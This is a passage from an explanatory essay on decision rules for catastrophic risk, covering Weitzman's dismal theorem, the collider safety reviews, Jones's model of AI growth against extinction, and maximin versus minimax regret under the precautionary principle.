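The table supports Posner's argument, but the right-hand column should also worry analysts. Slightly increasing the size of the disaster and slightly changing *η* raises the answer from under 1% of world output to 70%. Economists estimate *η* from how people save, insure and choose jobs, but those decisions don't involve choosing between 10% and 1% of normal consumption.

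### Rough probabilities

The other obvious weakness is the probability of 1 in 1,000. Phillips-Robins, who wants US agencies to keep using cost-benefit analysis for catastrophic risks, replies that officials cannot avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. Someone invited to a restaurant during an epidemic has to go or stay at home, and either choice reveals roughly how dangerous they think the restaurant is. Likewise, a government that does nothing about a threat has in effect judged that acting would cost more than it saved. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar argument using the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching. The engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warning, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

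This shows that a decision implies a probability, or at least a range of them, but not that the probability is reliable. Phillips-Robins quotes the philosopher Jon Elster, who observed that one could get a political scientist to state the chance that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would act on the answer. Phillips-Robins thinks poor estimates should be improved, since the biases that distort estimates also distort precautionary instincts. That is reasonable where estimates can improve. Sunstein, who otherwise defends cost-benefit analysis, accepts that regulators sometimes cannot assign probabilities at all and might then do better to guard against the worst case.

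Very small probabilities cause a different problem. An official might have to choose between an air pollution programme that will almost certainly save a few thousand lives and research with a barely measurable chance of preventing extinction. If extinction is bad enough, the research has the higher expected value at nearly any probability above zero. Philosophers call the extreme version of this *Pascal's mugging*, in which anybody can demand anything by claiming that a refusal might destroy the world.

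Ignoring all small probabilities is difficult to justify, because most people would accept a slightly lower chance of success in return for saving far more lives. If they keep accepting that trade, they end up with a tiny chance of saving an immense number, and it is hard to say at which step they should have stopped. Phillips-Robins's more practical answer is to distrust large claims in proportion to their size. Most programmes have modest effects, so an estimate of billions of lives saved is more likely to contain a mistake than an estimate of ten. On some models, the probability of the claimed benefit falls so quickly with its size that larger claims have a lower expected benefit. He also wants officials to give a convincing argument in words whenever an estimate depends on a tiny chance of a huge effect.

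### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman found a deeper difficulty, which arises even when everyone accepts expected utility and nobody makes outlandish claims. He called the result the dismal theorem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). It starts from the question of how much people today should give up so that people in the future can have a little more.

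Let *C* be future consumption, with today's set at 1, and let *Y* be the logarithm of *C*, which measures growth between now and then. Let *β* (beta) be the weight people give to the future simply because it is later. An extra unit of future consumption is then worth

*M* = *βC*<sup>−*η*</sup> = *βe*<sup>−*ηY*</sup>

units today. If the future is rich, *C* is large and *M* is small, so saving for it is hardly worthwhile. If the future is very poor, *M* is huge.

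Nobody knows what *Y* will be. Suppose first that it follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a known mean *μ* (mu) and a known standard deviation *s*. The expected value of *M* is

E[*M*] = *β* exp(−*ημ* + *η*²*s*²/2),

where exp(*x*) means *e*<sup>*x*</sup>. This is always finite, but it rises very quickly with *s*. Take *β* as 1, *η* as 2 and *μ* as 1, so that consumption typically grows to 2.7 times its present level. If *s* is 0.5, people should give up 0.22 units today for one extra unit later. They should give up 1 unit if *s* is 1, about 400 if *s* is 2, and nearly 9 million if *s* is 3. The average future has not changed at all. The spread has made a few desperately poor futures more likely, and an extra unit would be worth so much in those futures that they dominate the average.

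People also have to estimate *s* from their prior beliefs and *n* past observations. Weitzman assumes that the prior probability of a large *s* falls in proportion to *s*<sup>−*k*</sup>, where *k* is a fixed number. After the *n* observations, the probability is roughly proportional to *s*<sup>−(*n*+*k*)</sup>. More data make it fall more steeply but never rule out a large *s* entirely. Averaging the bell curves over every possible *s* gives *Y* a Student's *t* distribution, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has fat tails. Weitzman emphasises that the tails remain fat even after Bayesian learning, the standard way of updating beliefs on new evidence.

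To get the expected value of *M* now, one has to multiply the value for each *s* by the probability of that *s* and add up the results. For large *s*, the sum behaves like

∫ *s*<sup>−(*n*+*k*)</sup> exp(*η*²*s*²/2) d*s*,

and this is infinite. The first factor shrinks as a power of *s*, while the second grows as the exponential of its square, which eventually outruns any power. Suppose *n* + *k* is 100 and *η* is 2. Going from an *s* of 10 to an *s* of 20 divides the first factor by about 10<sup>30</sup> and multiplies the second by about 10<sup>260</sup>. A million observations would delay the point at which the second factor wins, but it would still win.

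Taken literally, the result implies that people today should give up everything they have for one extra certain unit of consumption in the future. Weitzman does not recommend this. He first sets a minimum level of consumption, linked to the value people place on their lives, which makes the amount they should give up finite. He then shows that this amount grows without limit as the minimum approaches zero.

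Climate change was his main example. Phillips-Robins cites an estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has a 90% chance of warming the planet by 2 to 5 degrees Celsius, which leaves about a 5% chance of more. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the chance of more than 6 degrees is about 0.3%. If the distribution has a fat tail, the chance of more than 10 degrees can exceed 1%. Decades of measurements near the middle of the range do little to show which distribution is right.

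Economists also have to estimate how much damage such warming would do. Weitzman, in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, challenges the common assumption that damage rises with the square of the temperature. A standard version puts the loss at 26% of output for 12 degrees of warming, an amount that would make much of the Earth too hot for people to live in. He tried an alternative that gives similar losses for mild warming but a loss of 50% at 6 degrees and 99% at 12. Nobody has observed warming this large, so past economic data can't show which assumption is more accurate.

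### Nordhaus's reply

The climate economist William Nordhaus (2010) thought the theorem was correct but applied only under limited conditions. The expected value of *M* is infinite only if three conditions all hold. First, people must not know the variance or be able to rule out values of *s* above some limit. Second, the value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Third, it must be possible for consumption to fall that far.

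The second condition has the same problem as Taleb and colleagues' infinite cost of ruin, and the natural solution is again to put a finite value on the worst outcome. People already do this with their own lives, since they accept some risk of death to get to work.

Once the loss has a limit, the result depends on where the analyst sets it. If *η* is 2 and consumption cannot fall below 1% of today's level, an extra unit in the worst case is worth 10,000 units today. If consumption cannot fall below 0.1%, the figure is a million. When the tail is fat, a fall to 0.1% is not much less likely than a fall to 1%, so moving the limit can change the recommended spending by a large factor. Phillips-Robins still prefers an arbitrary limit to abandoning the calculation, but he thinks officials should treat the results as a rough guide to direction.

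Weitzman (2011) had come to care less about the dismal theorem than about the simpler ideas behind it. Worse outcomes are generally less likely, but if their probability does not fall faster than their damage rises, the extremes contribute most of the expected loss. An analysis that leaves them out is then badly wrong, even when the expected loss is finite.

This part of his argument still seems sound. The theorem is less relevant to climate policy than it first appears, partly because it prices one *sure* unit of future consumption, which no climate policy can deliver. Cutting emissions costs money and only makes some of the bad futures less likely. But Nordhaus does not explain in his reply which tail an analyst should use. The philosopher Corey Dethier argues that the two economists disagreed less about the evidence than about which possibilities economic advice should take into account,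 and more data will not quickly settle that disagreement.

### Several catastrophes at once

The calculations so far deal with one threat at a time, as government agencies usually do. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), showed that this approach can lead to the wrong decision even when every probability and cost is known. When a society faces several catastrophes, each may be worth averting on its own even though averting all of them would be a mistake.

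In their model, catastrophes arrive at random and each permanently reduces everyone's consumption. Society can remove a threat by giving up a fixed share of consumption forever. Let *w* be the largest share people would give up to avert one threat if they ignored the possibility of averting the others, and let *τ* be the share that averting it costs. By the usual test, the threat is worth averting if *w* is larger than *τ*.

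Suppose *η* is 2, a pandemic has a *w* of 20% and a *τ* of 10%, and a second threat has a *w* of 10% and a *τ* of 9%. Each threat passes the test on its own. In the model, the benefits of averting them add up when measured as 1/(1 − *w*) − 1, which is 0.25 for the pandemic and 0.111 for the second threat. Before costs, averting the pandemic multiplies welfare by 1.25, and averting both multiplies it by 1.361. Averting the second threat after the pandemic therefore multiplies welfare by only 1.361/1.25, or 1.089. This is worth 8.2% of consumption but costs 9%, so society should avert only the pandemic.

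The second threat has become less important because people can expect to be richer without the pandemic, and a loss hurts richer people less. The effect gets stronger as the number of threats grows. Many small projects can also crowd each other out, so starting with the best and working down the list will not always find the best combination.

The correction follows from expected utility, so an agency could apply it without adopting any precautionary principle. But someone has to assess all the large threats together, because an agency that works only on floods cannot tell whether its project is worthwhile without knowing what other agencies are doing about pandemics. A rule of preventing every catastrophe whose harm exceeds the cost of prevention would have the same problem, and people would be less likely to notice it.

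### When the safety argument may be wrong

Particle colliders make a good test of cost-benefit analysis because the possible loss is total and physicists have tried hard to show that it will not happen. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people worried that it might create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter made partly of strange quarks. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it consumed the Earth.

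The laboratory asked four physicists to investigate the disaster scenario. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues found good theoretical reasons to reject each step of it. They also noted that the Moon has survived billions of years of cosmic rays striking its surface, which have caused about 10<sup>28</sup> collisions between iron nuclei.

The lunar argument has a gap, because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it would probably break up before doing any harm, while one made in a collider might be nearly at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up inside new stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. Since astronomers see only a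 few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, dangerous strangelets must be very rare. From this, Dar and colleagues calculated that the chance of disaster was at most about 2 in a billion per year of running the collider, and concluded that it was safe to run for 500 million years.

The physicist Adrian Kent found this reasoning alarming. A limit of 2 in a billion a year would allow the Earth's destruction to be more likely than not over 500 million years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, also converted the limit into expected deaths. Over the planned ten years, it would allow a risk of up to 2 in 100 million, or 120 expected deaths in a population of 6 billion. Kent doubted that any government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

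The first version of the Brookhaven report described a limit of roughly 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The physicists removed that judgement after Kent criticised it. The revised report does not specify an acceptable probability and relies mainly on theory.

Kent then asked what limit would match the way governments treat other dangers. British rules on radioactive waste aimed to keep the chance of serious harm to a small group below 1 in a million per year. Treating the whole population with the same care would mean a limit of about 10<sup>−15</sup> per year, or one in a million billion, and counting future generations could lower it to 10<sup>−22</sup>. Some physicists preferred to compare colliders with asteroids, which might cause human extinction with a probability of around 10<sup>−9</sup> per year. Kent did not see why people should accept a new risk because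 they already face an unavoidable one.

His argument has limits, which he mostly acknowledged. The figure of 120 is the highest number of expected deaths that the astronomical evidence allows, and the true number may well be zero. He deliberately left out the theoretical arguments, although physicists found them the most convincing. A full cost-benefit analysis would also count the lives that physics might later help save. But an official who relied on that benefit would have to admit to taking a risk for it, and nobody at Brookhaven had described the experiment in that way.

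Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised an objection that applies to any report of a tiny probability. A report can give only the probability of disaster if its own argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*),

where P(*X* | *A*) means the probability of *X* given *A*. Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The second term is then one in a million, so the true risk is about a thousand times what the report says. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

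A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get. Hospital staff get 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong even though lives depend on them. They separate three sources of error:

- The *calculation* may be wrong. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.
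- The *model* may leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
- The *theory* may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it from within.

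The strangelet calculation had about 30 steps. Even if each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the risk that the calculation reported. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the calculation did have a flaw. It had overlooked the same problem that weakens Taleb and colleagues' appeal to the Earth's long record, which is that only survivors can examine such a record.

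The same question came up over the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth and 10<sup>31</sup> across the visible universe, and concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat". Four of the five physicists worked in CERN's own theory division. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>. The physics may justify such a figure, but nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake.

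Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, the chance of it destroying the Earth must be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a serious flaw in the report's argument is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified such a low figure, and asked for further analysis by people outside theoretical physics before anyone relied on the report.

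The weak point is the probability of disaster if the safety argument fails. A mistake in a proof that something is safe does not usually make it dangerous. After correcting the strangelet argument, Tegmark and Bostrom still put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about dropping a pencil. Since there is no plausible way for this to destroy the world, not dropping it seems just as risky. The collider is a harder case because physicists had described a mechanism for disaster, but it required several unlikely things to be true together. A chance of disaster well below 0.15% if the argument fails therefore seems defensible, though this remains a judgement that even the most careful physics calculation cannot supply.

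Several independent arguments for safety give more assurance than one very precise argument. The LHC safety case first argues that microscopic black holes would evaporate. Second, stable ones would probably carry an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth, which has survived. Third, even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see. Each argument covers some of the ways the others might fail. Ord and colleagues also recommend having a separate team attack the safety case, which would partly answer Kent's complaint that the experts had a stake in the experiment.

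### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones has applied the same tools to a danger that comes with very large benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he asked how long people should keep developing artificial intelligence if it raised living standards by 10% a year but carried a 1% chance of human extinction each year they continued. He assumed they could stop at any time and keep what they had gained.

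Let *g* be the growth rate, *δ* (delta) the yearly risk and *T* the number of years before stopping. Society chooses *T* to maximise

*e*<sup>−*δT*</sup> × *u*(*c*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*gT*</sup>),

which is the chance of surviving multiplied by the utility of the consumption people end up with, where *c*<sub>0</sub> is consumption at the start. The best moment to stop is when a year of life is worth *g*/*δ* times a year's consumption, or ten times with these numbers. Jones starts from a value of six times, based on what people pay to reduce their risk of dying. As people get richer, they have more to lose and less to gain from further growth, so the value rises until it reaches ten.

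| Risk aversion (*η*) | Years before stopping | Consumption by then | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

Changing *η* alone therefore changes the best choice from accepting a one in three chance of extinction to stopping within five years. When *η* is 1, utility keeps rising as people get richer, but more and more slowly. When it is 2 or 3, utility has a ceiling, and people in rich countries are already so close to it that even very fast growth adds little. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the best choice is not to start, at every level of risk aversion in the table.

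Jones also considers what happens if the technology cures diseases. The acceptable risk is then much higher, even for very cautious people, because longer lives are the same kind of gain as the lives at stake, and they do not lose value the way extra consumption does.

The model assumes that the yearly risk is constant and known and that people learn nothing more about it, so waiting for information has no value. It also leaves out spending to make the technology safer, which Jones examined in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He noted that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. His calculations generally supported spending at least 1% of output a year on reducing the risk from AI, even if people today care nothing for future generations. The result depends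 on how much the spending reduces the risk, and there is little evidence about that.

### What US agencies have to do

American agencies write their cost-benefit analyses under Circular A-4, guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The 2003 version has no separate method for catastrophic risks. Agencies should estimate the probabilities of different outcomes where they can, and must formally analyze uncertainty for rules with effects above $1 billion a year. In 2022, Phillips-Robins proposed adding explicit guidance on catastrophic and existential risks. He had found no public regulatory analysis that tried to calculate the value of reducing the danger from pandemics, bioterrorism or hostile AI.

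The office revised the circular in November 2023, lowering the standard discount rate to 2% and giving agencies more room to account for risk aversion. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 version.

The return to the 2003 circular weakens the case for leaving catastrophes to cost-benefit analysis as agencies practise it. Posner's defenders can say that expected utility already counts risk aversion, but under the circular, agencies should generally assume that society is risk-neutral (the row with *η* at zero in the first table above) and explain any other assumption. The circular also uses discount rates of 3% and 7%, although agencies can try a lower rate when a rule affects future generations. A loss of $1 trillion a century from now counts as $138 billion today at 2%, $52 billion at 3% and just over $1 billion at 7%. Weitzman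 argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that fat tails can matter more than discounting, but they affect the result only if the analysis includes them.

The 2003 version does contain one tool that suits catastrophic threats. When an agency cannot estimate a rule's benefit, it may ask how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion a year and the agency accepts Posner's $600 trillion as the cost of extinction. The rule would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 600,000. Officials still have to judge whether it would do that much, but they don't need to know the exact probability.

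## Decision rules for threats without known probabilities

Officials can use break-even analysis without naming an exact probability of disaster, but they still have to judge whether a regulation would reduce that probability enough to justify its cost. When they cannot judge that, they could use a decision rule that considers only the possible outcomes. Under *maximin*, they choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under *minimax regret*, they measure how far each option could fall short of the best choice in hindsight, and choose the option with the smallest maximum shortfall. Philosophers and economists have proposed both rules as exact versions of the precautionary principle, but the two can lead to opposite choices.

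### The dying lake

In an example from Sven Ove Hansson, discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lake is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Its managers can add iron acetate or do nothing. Some scientists think the iron would save the lake, which will otherwise die. Others think the lake will recover by itself, and still others think it will die whatever anyone does. All agree that the iron would harm land animals that drink the water, though this would be less serious than losing the lake. Suppose the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5.

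| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Add iron** | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
| **Do nothing** | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

Under maximin the managers do nothing, because −12 is better than −17. To use minimax regret, they subtract each outcome from the best outcome in its column.

| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Largest regret |
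|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Add iron** | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Do nothing** | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Now they add the iron, because they could regret that by 5 at most. (The encyclopedia prints the first −5 in the upper table as 5, but its regret figures are correct only for −5.)

Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, treats maximin as the formal version of precaution because he sees taking precautions as avoiding the worst cases. In his example, the worst case is a dead lake with poisoned animals around it. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits that a precaution would sacrifice. Minimax regret can also justify a measure that may not work, if omitting it could cause enough damage.

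Both rules ignore how likely each group of scientists is to be right. Adding the iron gains 7 if it saves the lake and loses 5 otherwise, so if managers knew the probability that it works, it would be worth adding when that probability was above 5/12, or about 42%. Managers who followed maximin would refuse to add it even at 99%, and those who followed minimax regret would add it even at 1%.

Under minimax regret, an option that the managers reject can also change their choice between the other options, and it is hard to see why it should. Suppose a contractor offers to drain and restock the lake, which would work whatever the cause but has costs that count as −9. The largest regrets become 8 for adding iron, 7 for doing nothing and 9 for draining. The rule now implies that the managers should reject the offer, but also that they should do nothing instead of adding iron.

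### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

Few people would use maximin for every decision. A person who did would take an option worth either 7 or 6 over one worth either 15 or 5, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed using maximin as a precautionary principle only under certain conditions, most of which he took from John Rawls's work on justice:

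- Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely unreliable.
- The decision-makers care little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes Gardiner's illustration of a choice between two options. The first leads to either $100 or being shot, and the second leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would choose the second option and give up the chance of an extra $50.

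Climate change, one of Gardiner's main examples, is a fair test because it would harm nearly everyone. *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* (Jeroen Hopster, 2021) discusses the possible collapse of the marine ice sheet in West Antarctica, which could eventually raise the sea by about 3.3 metres and would probably be irreversible. Scientists have good physical reasons to take this threat seriously, but they cannot say exactly when the collapse would start. The threat is therefore realistic and arguably unacceptable, but any estimate of its probability is unreliable.

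The condition about gains is harder to meet. Gardiner argues that the cost of stabilising emissions is large but manageable for the world economy. Sunstein replies that nations following maximin would have to spend so much, so quickly, that energy prices would rise steeply and cause poverty and unemployment. Both may be right, because Gardiner means stabilising emissions and Sunstein means doing everything possible to remove the worst case. The condition might therefore justify a substantial climate policy but not the most drastic one.

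Whether the condition holds also depends on who the decision-makers are. In Charles Jones's calculations, people in rich countries gained little from further growth if they were fairly averse to risk, so they might care little about the gains they lose to a precaution. A family without electricity would care about losing those gains, and a collective threat affects both groups. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition more strictly, to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no possible gain can outweigh them. But poverty kills people too, so the gains lost to a precaution may include lives.

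Maximin is attractive only if the cautious option guarantees a tolerable minimum, and one country's caution may not guarantee that against a collective threat. Suppose cutting emissions lowers a country's payoff by 1, and a climate disaster will lower it by 100 unless most other countries also cut theirs. If the country cuts its emissions and the others don't, it ends up with −101. If it does nothing, its worst outcome is −100. Under maximin it should therefore do nothing, just as the lake's managers should. All the countries together could guarantee the tolerable minimum, so Gardiner's rule suits a binding worldwide agreement much better than a decision by one government alone.

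The philosopher of science Daniel Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that cases meeting the conditions are so easy that many rules would lead to the same choice. The conditions therefore give no guidance on what to do when a precaution is expensive or might fail. Sunstein likewise finds it trivial that people should pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe. Gardiner's list of conditions can still help two people who accept it work out whether they disagree about the evidence, the harm or the cost.

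### When maximin misleads

Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, has proposed a version of his own. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argued that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible, for three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians may delay precautions without justification when the costs come now and the benefits come much later, and sometimes nobody knows the probabilities. Only the third is a reason to depart from cost-benefit analysis, because the first two are failures to follow it.

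In his 2024 paper, Sunstein defends maximin against some of its critics. Economists objected to Rawls that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow the rule, since anyone else would accept a tiny chance of disaster for a large enough gain. Sunstein answers that this objection assumes people know the chance is tiny. He also rejects Phillips-Robins's argument, based on the example of going to a restaurant in an epidemic, that choices reveal probabilities. Suppose an urn holds 250 balls, some blue and some green, and a player wins $1,000 for drawing a blue ball and loses $1,000 for drawing a green one. If someone decides to play, an observer learns something about the player but still doesn't know how likely a blue ball is.

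But Sunstein thinks complete uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually estimate a range for the probability of catastrophe, such as between 1% and 5%. They also often know the size of the possible gains and losses, so they can roughly compare costs and benefits without probabilities. Suppose that allowing a new technology would be $2 billion a year better than banning it in the best case and $10 million a year worse in the worst case. Maximin favours the ban, but if these were the only two outcomes, the ban would have the higher expected value only if the bad one had a probability above 99.5%. Most governments would be right to allow the technology, though they might be right to ban it if the worst case were the loss of a city.

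A society that applied maximin to one danger after another could also ruin itself. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other dangers that are extremely bad but not catastrophic, and up to 90% likely. If it spends heavily to eliminate even one of the possible catastrophes, it may have nothing left for these other dangers. Martin and Pindyck found the same difficulty with averting several catastrophes, but here nobody knows the probabilities needed to correct it.

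He concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and the cautious option does not sacrifice too much. These conditions exclude some of the cases people worry about most, such as artificial intelligence, where he thinks eliminating the worst-case scenarios would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He doesn't think any simple rule can settle the hardest cases, but he considers strong protective measures reasonable when catastrophe is a real danger, its probability is unknown and waiting for more information would be imprudent.

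### Does the principle forbid its own precautions?

Sunstein's best-known objection to the precautionary principle is that it leads to paralysis. If people must avoid anything that might do serious harm, they must also avoid many precautions, since restrictions can do harm too. For example, growing golden rice might damage an ecosystem, but banning it might leave children short of vitamin A. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that the Wingspread statement covers threats to both human health and the environment but gives no guidance for cases where protecting one harms the other.

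Randall's version partly avoids this problem, because few side effects of regulation meet its threshold of credible evidence of disproportionate harm. Steel agrees that the objection needs an answer but does not think an evidence threshold is enough by itself. When there is equally good evidence that the precaution could do serious harm, the principle still recommends both taking and avoiding it.

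Steel also rejects two other common replies. The philosopher Per Sandin suggested that people should apply the principle to one kind of danger at a time. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, and the risk of breeding resistant bacteria belongs to a different discussion. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a serious and plausible harm in this way, and Sunstein's complaint was precisely that people fixate on one danger at a time. Others appeal to the common belief that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. But imposing a regulation is also an action, so this belief counts against any regulation that causes harm.

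### Far-fetched threats

The paralysis objection is strongest when a bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to require a precaution. The philosopher Neil Manson compared this version of the principle with Pascal's argument that people should believe in God to avoid a possible hell. But there could instead be a god who punishes people for believing out of fear. Likewise, any precaution could itself lead to catastrophe. Some readers of Gelman's blog ran into this problem when they argued over whether GM crops might kill the bees or save them.

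Most defenders of the principle therefore require a threat to be realistic, but they disagree about what that means. The philosopher David Resnik, who thinks people should take reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats, judges plausibility by such things as whether a hypothesis is coherent, has precedents and explains the facts. He accepts that a threat can be plausible even if it will almost certainly not happen. Hopster looks for a well-understood mechanism, independent lines of evidence, agreement among good experts, historical precedents and signs that the system is prone to surprises.

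Hopster also says that people should first decide whether a threat is realistic, and only then let the size of the harm lower the amount of evidence they require. The conspiracy theory that 5G phone masts cause terrible illnesses fails the first step, so the severity of the illnesses is irrelevant. But if there are good grounds for fearing that reflecting sunlight to cool the planet could cause a catastrophe, even limited evidence would be enough to justify holding back the technology.

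The threshold of evidence for recognising a threat has to be low enough for the precautionary principle to be useful. Turner and Hartzell warn that if officials need a great deal of evidence, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was invented for. Hansson found no easy, principled way to set the threshold, and nobody seems to have found one since.

Carter and Peterson's *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle* describes a problem with letting the size of the harm affect the standard of evidence. Somebody has to decide how bad the harm is, and people with different interests will disagree. In 2012 a spider thought to be extinct turned up on a building site in Texas and held up a $15 million road project for several weeks. Environmentalists and construction workers differed greatly over how much its extinction would matter. Such disagreement is a serious problem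 in ordinary environmental disputes, but probably less so for the worst collective threats, since almost everyone would call the death of most of humanity severe.

Carter and Peterson also ask how to combine the probability a model gives with confidence in the model. If scientists multiply the two, lower confidence reduces the overall probability, so a poorly understood threat is less likely to count as realistic. Carter and Peterson think this is backwards. Hopster defends multiplication as long as the outcome is fixed as the worst that could realistically happen. He argues that weaker evidence should then make people less worried.

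His defence leaves out the point Ord and colleagues made about colliders, that if the model is wrong, an outcome may be far more likely than calculated. Hopster's practical advice is safer than his formula, because he would have officials plan for the upper end when experts can give only a range, such as 0.001% to 10%.

### Is the principle redundant?

Some critics regard the precautionary principle as a muddled form of cost-benefit analysis, and the philosopher Greg Bognar has argued that Gardiner's version is redundant. Gardiner's own example shows why this objection is serious. One option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap. If $100 is worth 2, $50 is worth 1, a slap −1 and being shot −1,000,000, someone maximising expected utility would choose the second option whenever the chance of being shot was above 3 in a million, even if the slap was certain,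 so almost any guess about the odds leads to the same choice as maximin.

A defender can reply that this is a good reason not to guess. An official who can show that a decision is right at almost any probability gains nothing by picking a specific probability, and might mislead people about how much anyone knows. Picking one would be Hansson's tuxedo fallacy again. Treating every outcome as equally likely does not avoid the fallacy, because the probabilities then depend on how people list the outcomes. If the list for the new liquid in the chemical depot is "leak" and "no leak", the chance of a leak is a half. Splitting "leak" into "large leak" and "small leak" raises it to two-thirds.

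Hopster argues that cost-benefit analysts face a dilemma over catastrophes whose probability is very uncertain. If they include these catastrophes, they cannot give a precise recommendation, but if they leave them out, they ignore what may be the most important outcomes. He accepts that cost-benefit analysis is better when the probabilities are clear, and would use the precautionary principle only when they are not.

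Officials can often use cost-benefit analysis to judge a precaution even when they know only a range for the threat's probability. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a probability between 0.001% and 10%. The expected loss is between $10 million and $100 billion. A precaution that removes the threat for $5 million is worth taking at any probability in the range, and one that costs $200 billion is not worth taking at any of them, at least before counting risk aversion. Officials need something more than cost-benefit analysis only for precautions that cost between $10 million and $100 billion, though these include most measures that governments would argue about.

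In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), the philosopher Lara Buchak offers a middle course in which people give extra weight to bad outcomes without ignoring good ones. In one of her examples, a cautious person squares the probability of the better outcomes. A 99% chance of avoiding disaster then gets a weight of about 98%, so a 1% chance of disaster counts as almost 2%. Her method often leads to the same advice as a strong precautionary principle but still takes costs into account. It needs probabilities, though, so it cannot replace a rule for cases without them.

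### Peterson's impossibility theorems

In 2006 Martin Peterson argued that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a decision rule because it contradicts other requirements that reasonable people accept. Stewart (2025) proved more general versions of Peterson's two theorems in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*.

One theorem concerns a simple rule about the chance of catastrophe. If one option is more likely than another to cause a catastrophe, people should reject it, and if both are equally likely to do so, either is acceptable. Consider two options:

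| | No catastrophe | A million deaths | A billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| **Y** | 97% | 1% | 2% |

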